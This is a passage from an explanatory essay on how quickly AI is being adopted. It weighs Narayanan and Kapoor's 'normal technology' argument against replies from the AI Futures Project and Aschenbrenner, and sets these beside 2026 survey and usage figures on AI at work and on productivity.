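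Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for expecting the later stages to take decades. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people need evidence that a system is safe. Developers often have to learn from real use, as they did with self-driving cars, and can only expand as fast as they find and fix the errors. Organisations also have to rearrange their work, as factory owners did for electric motors. They don't think the effects will be small, since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

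They also dispute the evidence that AI is already spreading unusually fast. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults under 65 said they had used generative AI, a higher share than had used personal computers at a similar stage. But the same survey implied that people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. Personal computers were also expensive, so buying one was probably a bigger commitment than trying a free chatbot.

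Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. A doctor or lawyer can consult a chatbot on their own. They also argued that AI companies could use their own models to speed up AI research. That would require only a few thousand people to change how they work, so slow adoption in hospitals and schools wouldn't prevent very rapid progress in the models.

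Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had offered another reply in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI that could join a company like a remote employee, using its existing software and messages. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI worker could adapt to the existing office or do much of the reorganising itself. If so, adoption could be slow for years and then speed up suddenly once the models were good enough.

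This is probably the most serious objection, because it means the speed of adoption depends on capability after all. It also depends on AI being able to handle unclear goals and poor feedback, where METR found that models were still weak. Kapoor was not surprised by those results, according to Newsroom America. But the results are for the models of late 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is supposed to hold for much better ones.

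### Trying AI, using it and producing more

The figures for 2026 support both sides, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, that 1.2 billion people used its products every week. That is about one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after ChatGPT opened to the public. Few of Kurzweil's adoption forecasts required a faster pace. But people could try ChatGPT free on a phone or computer they already owned, and the weekly figure counts someone who uses it once a week the same as someone who works with it all day.

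Use at work is much less intensive. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. So about seven in ten of those who used it at work didn't use it daily. A forecast that "most employees use AI" would be true if "use" meant a few times a year, but badly wrong if it meant every day.

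Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. The overall share is lower than Gallup's 53 percent, perhaps partly because a survey of businesses counts a bakery with four employees the same as a bank with 100,000. Employees may also use chatbots without their managers' knowledge, as Alexander and the AI Futures Project argued.

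Neither survey measures whether people produce more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied this in Denmark by linking surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours up to 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, such as teaching, accounting and programming. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the researchers ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 percent. These workers had far weaker models than those available in 2026, so the study is weak evidence about what the newest tools could do.

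The most striking evidence of changed output comes from Anthropic, where AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress, according to a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that Newsroom America mentions. Anthropic has unusually few obstacles to adopting AI because its employees build the models, know their faults, and can test much of the resulting code by running it. A hospital that wanted a similar gain couldn't safely test the model's answers on patients, so it would need staff who could tell when the model was wrong.
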